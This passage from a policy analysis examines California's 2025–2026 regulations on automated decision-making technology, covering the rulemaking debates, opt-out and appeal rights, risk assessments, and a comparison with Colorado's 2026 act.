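Legal and political pressure probably contributed too. Board member Drew Liebert acknowledged at the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025) in May that critics had accused the agency of "traveling over our skis". He said the agency was listening and trying to strike a balance. The record doesn't show how much each pressure contributed, although the number of letters clearly did not decide the outcome.

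In its final estimates, the agency expected the rules to cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion, and to bring $282 billion in benefits over the same period. Neither figure is much help in judging the right to opt out or appeal, because the costs are for the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, and most of the benefits come from an expected fall in crime due to those audits and the risk assessments. TechNet, a technology industry group, called the benefits overblown.

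### Critics on both sides

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the board in March 2024 that the drafts would cover simple algorithms and a firm's ads to its own customers, and that they went beyond what voters had asked for. The board later removed the advertising provisions, but CalChamber (2025) still predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy" and accused the board of ignoring about 400 pages of comments. That complaint is fair about the last round of comments, which changed little, but it is hard to defend as a description of the whole process because the Chamber had won several of its main points by May.

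TechNet argued in July 2025 that a privacy agency should focus on privacy rather than regulate automated technology broadly. Urban had already answered this objection in March 2024 by pointing to the use of personal information. Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, said adopting the rules would let the agency monitor how they worked and adjust them. Mactaggart made the same point when he finally voted yes, saying that "nothing is written in stone".

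De la Torre worried that the drafts conflicted with Governor Newsom's executive order on AI. Laird saw no inconsistency, and Le pointed out that the order mainly concerned the state government's own use of generative AI. Staff briefed the governor's office on the March 2024 draft and received no comments. By spring 2025, Newsom and about two dozen legislators were pressing the agency for changes. The board made its largest cuts that same spring, although CalChamber said that their requests were ignored.

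Labour unions thought the rules did too little. A representative of the California Nurses Association said in March 2024 that hospitals describe their algorithms as advisory, but nurses risk discipline if they don't follow them. Nurses in that position are formally in charge of a decision but have little freedom to change it. Ivan Fernández of the state labour federation objected in July 2025 that the tools could still take over decisions about workers' livelihoods with hardly any oversight.

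The board kept employment among the covered decisions. In May 2025, Maureen Mahoney, the agency's deputy director for policy, told the board about pending state bills that went further than its rules, including one to stop employers relying primarily on automated systems to hire, promote, discipline or fire people. She said the legislature was "in a better position to go further" because it could change the statute. This division of work is sensible, but it gave workers no stronger protection until such a bill passed.

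After the March 2024 vote, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted in *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* that the man behind Proposition 24 now thought some of the rules went too far. In November, it warned in *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* that some board members wanted weaker rules. Le had said at the meeting that the agency began with "a very consumer friendly set of regulations" and now had to work out which parts needed to stay.

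### The threat from Washington

While the board was finishing its rules, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that could have made them unenforceable. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws and regulations on AI or automated decision-making, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Mahoney told the board in July 2025 that the agency had sent the House a letter of opposition and had worked against the moratorium with other states' privacy regulators, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript. The Senate removed the provision. Mahoney and Kemp presented the opposition as the agency's work, so it is not evidence of Urban's own views.

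President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state regulation by itself, so judges would decide any such challenge. In Congress, three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were pending as of 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

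## What do the adopted rules let a person do, and is that a right to contest?

Suppose someone in California applies online for a loan, and the lender's software rejects the application without any person looking at it. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the rejection is a significant decision and the software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The lender must notify the applicant beforehand, offer either an opt-out or an appeal, and explain the decision on request.

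Many real lenders hold personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The CCPA doesn't apply to that information. Loan decisions based on it are therefore outside the ADMT rules, according to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses. National Law Review's *GLBA Won’t Save You* (2026) calls the exemption "a narrow doorway" and warns lenders that state regulators have started to test it. This example assumes that the federal act doesn't cover the lender's data.

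### A refused loan, step by step

1. The lender must give the applicant a "Pre-use Notice" no later than when it collects the information it plans to feed to the software. The notice has to name the specific decision, the categories of information that affect the software's output, and how the lender uses that output. It also has to explain how to opt out, or how to appeal if the lender offers an appeal instead.
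2. If the lender offers an opt-out, the applicant can use it without proving their identity. The lender must then not run the software on their information. If it has already started, it has 15 business days to stop and to pass the instruction on to its contractors.
3. If the lender offers an appeal, the applicant can send in information after the refusal. A human reviewer must consider it, know how to interpret the software's output, and have the authority to overturn the decision.
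4. Either way, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's logic and of the outcome, including whether the output was the only factor.
5. The lender has 10 business days to acknowledge an appeal or a request for an explanation, and 45 calendar days to answer it. It can take another 45 days if it tells the applicant why.

The opt-out is mainly useful before the decision. An applicant who opts out after a refusal can stop the lender from using the software on them again, but the lender has no duty to reconsider the refusal. The rules also do not require a human to decide in the software's place. The lender designs the alternative process and must describe it in the notice.

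The explanation must let the applicant understand how the software turned their information into a result. The lender can leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its security or fraud prevention. It can tell applicants how their result compares with other people's, but it isn't required to do that or to let them test the software. Stewart's complaint about explanations therefore still applies.

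The deadlines are also long. An applicant who wants to read the explanation before appealing could wait 90 days for it and another 90 for the result of the appeal. They can appeal straight away, but then they have to guess what went wrong.

A separate right to correct personal information helps if the problem is a wrong fact, such as an out-of-date income. The lender can refuse the correction if it finds the figure more likely than not to be accurate. If it got the figure from someone else and has no documents supporting it, the applicant's word may be enough. But correcting the file doesn't require the lender to decide again, so the applicant would still have to appeal or reapply.

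### If a loan officer makes the decision

If the software only scores the application and a loan officer decides, the ADMT rules don't apply as long as the officer understands the score, considers other information and can change the result. The applicant then has no right under those rules to a notice, an opt-out, an appeal or an explanation, even if the score strongly influenced the officer's decision.

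The California Privacy Protection Agency explained this choice in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It wanted to "focus on a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time", make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, and bring them closer to other jurisdictions' laws. It added that it might revisit the definition. In its replies to the last round of comments, the agency denied that this narrower definition was still too broad.

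The loan officer needs almost the same qualifications as the reviewer who hears appeals, but the appeal reviewer must consider what the applicant sends in, while the loan officer may never hear from the applicant. A lender can therefore avoid the duty to hear applicants by having a qualified employee review applications before the decision instead of appeals after it. Wyrick Robbins suggests that businesses consider adding human review for this reason. But the officer has to review every application, while an appeal reviewer sees only the disputed ones.

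Another open question about the definition, raised by Wyrick Robbins, is whether technology can "replace" human decision-making if no human ever made the decision. If it can't, a company that used software from the start would escape the rules. The drafting history suggests that the rules do cover such a company. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that would "execute a decision", and the agency later deleted those words because it thought "replace human decisionmaking" already covered them.

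The rules exclude spreadsheets and calculators only if they don't replace human decision-making. The agency worded this condition to match the California Civil Rights Council's separate employment regulations on automated-decision systems.

### Jobs, admissions and work schedules

Businesses can make some fully automated decisions without offering an opt-out or an appeal. An employer can use software to reject job applicants this way if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The same exception covers admission to educational programmes. Another exception covers software that a business uses only to assign work or set pay, with the same conditions on performance and discrimination.

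| Fully automated decision | Must the business offer an opt-out or an appeal? |
|---|---|
| Loan, housing or healthcare | Yes |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal at work | Yes |
| Diploma, suspension or expulsion in education | Yes |
| Hiring or admission | Not if the exception applies |
| Assigning employees' work, or setting pay | Not if the exception applies |

In these cases the business still has to give the notice, name any exception it relies on, and explain the decision on request. A rejected job applicant may therefore learn how the software assessed them without anyone having to reconsider the decision. An employer that meets the exception doesn't have to consider an objection from someone like the applicant in Vinhcent Le's example, who wanted a qualification to count as experience.

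The employer also decides, at least initially, whether its own software works and doesn't discriminate. An earlier draft required businesses to identify certain evaluations, policies and training in their risk assessments for ADMT, but the agency removed that requirement to simplify implementation. Policies to ensure that the software works and doesn't discriminate are now only an example of a safeguard a business may consider. An employer can therefore rely on the exception without a record that would let an outsider check its judgment.

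The rules protect gig workers less than employees. Assigning work counts as a significant decision only for employees, so the rules don't cover an app that decides which independent contractor gets the next delivery. They do cover software that sets the contractor's pay, but the exception for pay may apply.

The CCPA's own limits exclude more decisions from the rules. Wyrick Robbins lists exemptions for healthcare providers and medical information, and for much of what credit reporting agencies do, which affects lending, housing and employment. Government bodies and many non-profits aren't "businesses" under the law, so a state university can automate its admissions without following these rules. Within the five areas on the agency's list, the opt-out or appeal will probably matter most to employees demoted, passed over for promotion or dismissed by software, and to some tenants.

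### Does the appeal amount to contestation?

In *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the California Privacy Protection Agency describes the rules as implementing rights "to access and opt–out" of ADMT. The agency doesn't claim to have created a right to contest, so whether the rules create one is a matter of interpretation.

The appeal looks like a way to contest a decision, while an opt-out only lets a person avoid automated decision-making, without anyone reconsidering a decision. The business chooses which of the two to offer, so on this reading, Californians can contest an automated decision only if the business that made it lets them.

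Many businesses may choose to offer appeals instead of an opt-out. A lender that offers an opt-out needs another way to decide the applications of everyone who opts out, while a lender that offers appeals needs staff only for the people who object after a refusal. If those people are as rare as the internet users who sent copyright counter-notices in Urban's earlier research, appeals will cost little. It would be worrying if businesses offered appeals widely because hardly anyone uses them.

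Several features could keep the number of appeals low. The agency deleted a draft requirement to notify people of adverse significant decisions. The remaining notice comes before the decision, possibly weeks before, and may be part of a longer privacy notice. People have little reason to study appeal instructions before anything has gone wrong. Refused borrowers often still get a notice afterward, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to send one. A dismissed worker will know about the dismissal but may not remember that software made the decision or that an appeal is available.

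The reviewer also works for or answers to the business that made the decision. The rules give the reviewer no test for what makes a decision wrong. They also don't require the business to give reasons when it rejects an appeal, though it must give them when it refuses to correct someone's information or refuses a request for an explanation of ADMT, and that difference seems hard to justify.

Outsiders may not find out how often appeals succeed. Businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year must publish how many requests they receive, grant and deny. These counts cover ADMT opt-outs and requests for explanations, but not appeals. Businesses must keep records of consumer requests for two years, which probably includes appeals, so the agency could ask for them. Researchers might have to rely on interviews, as Urban's team did when studying counter-notices.

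Some of the drafting does address real obstacles, including the sort of obstruction that European regulators found in the handling of requests to be forgotten. An appeal must be easy and take few steps, and the business can't retaliate against someone for opting out or asking for an explanation. The agency also removed a proposed exception that would have let businesses refuse an opt-out on grounds of security, fraud prevention or safety. None of this helps people whose employer or lender has a qualified person review the system's output before the decision is made.

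### What a risk assessment adds

The rules also contain systemic governance, mainly in the form of risk assessments, which don't depend on anyone complaining. A business must weigh the privacy risks of a planned use of personal information against its benefits before it does any of the following:

- sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising
- processes sensitive information, such as health data or precise location, with some exceptions for personnel matters
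- uses ADMT for a significant decision
- infers things such as performance or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers
- infers such things from someone's presence in a sensitive place, such as a clinic or a food pantry
- uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology such as facial or emotion recognition

The fourth item partly makes up for the narrow definition of ADMT. An employer that uses software to monitor its staff and infer how well they perform must conduct a risk assessment even if a manager makes every decision about them.

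The business must identify its specific purpose, the minimum information it needs, the benefits, the harms to privacy and any safeguards. For ADMT, it must also describe the software's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. Someone who takes part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment. A company that supplies ADMT to another business for significant decisions must give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment.

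The business then writes a risk assessment report. The definition of the report covers the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the decision on whether to proceed, but the report doesn't have to include the benefits and harms that the business is supposed to weigh.

Even this report doesn't automatically go to the agency. For assessments from 2026 and 2027, businesses must tell the agency by 1 April 2028 how many they did, for which activities, and which categories of personal information were involved. An executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business did the assessments. This submission is closer to a count than a summary, although the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) calls it a "summary of their risk assessment information". Businesses whose processing began before the rules took effect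 have until the end of 2027 to assess it.

An earlier draft would have made businesses submit abridged versions of their assessments. The agency dropped this after commenters asked for less paperwork, and argued that the remaining information is enough to check whether businesses are following the rules and to publish a summary. That information is plausibly enough to find businesses that did no assessment. Wyrick Robbins warns that the agency could compare submissions with privacy policies and pursue companies that admit to a covered activity but filed nothing. But the number of assessments a business reports doesn't show whether they were done well. To check that, the agency or the attorney general has to demand the report, which the business must supply within 30 days, and they need some reason to pick that business.

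The agency also rewrote section 7154, which now states that the "goal" of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The agency said that this is the goal in the CCPA, and that businesses would find it clearer to have the goal and the requirements in one place. But the section doesn't order a business to stop if its own assessment finds that the risks are greater. The business could record that it will go ahead and still have completed the required steps.

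Individual complaints can affect this system in one way. A business must update its assessment within 45 days of a material change, and the agency gives numerous consumer complaints about privacy risks as an example of what may count. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues recommended this kind of link between individual cases and the whole system. This link would work better if businesses also had to look for patterns in appeals.

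### Colorado's different choice

Consumer Watchdog called the adopted package "gutted" in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, but acknowledged that it still gives Californians more protection than people have in most states. Colorado has since gone further on several points. In May 2026 it repealed its 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems and replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

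| | California's ADMT rules | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Decides without real human involvement | "Materially influences" the decision, for example by scoring or ranking |
| Areas | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare | The same areas, plus insurance and essential government services, with broad exemptions for healthcare bodies and insurers |
| Before the decision | Detailed notice, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | Short notice, no opt-out |
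| After an adverse decision | Explanation on request, and an appeal if the business chose to offer one | Notice within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Because of the difference in the first row, the case of the loan officer with a score falls outside California's rules but inside Colorado's if the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers Colorado's test more precise than the one in the 2024 act. The test also resembles the "substantially facilitates" wording that California dropped, partly to align with other jurisdictions. Colorado's act applies to lenders too, and lets them use their existing federal credit notices if those contain the required information.

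Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, finds that both frameworks pair an early notice with individual rights, but notes that Colorado's rights come after an adverse outcome. This makes the Colorado act closer to a right to contest. People learn of the adverse outcome, what part the software played and how to ask for a review. The reviewer must have training and must not simply default to the software's output.

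The phrase "commercially reasonable" is the weak point. A company that refuses thousands of people a day could argue that reviewing all their cases would cost too much, even though those people are the most likely to have had no human look at their case. The act doesn't define the phrase or set a deadline for the review. Unlike California's rules, it also doesn't expressly require the reviewer to consider what the person submits. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, which could fill some of the gaps.

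Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's compliance deadline, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.
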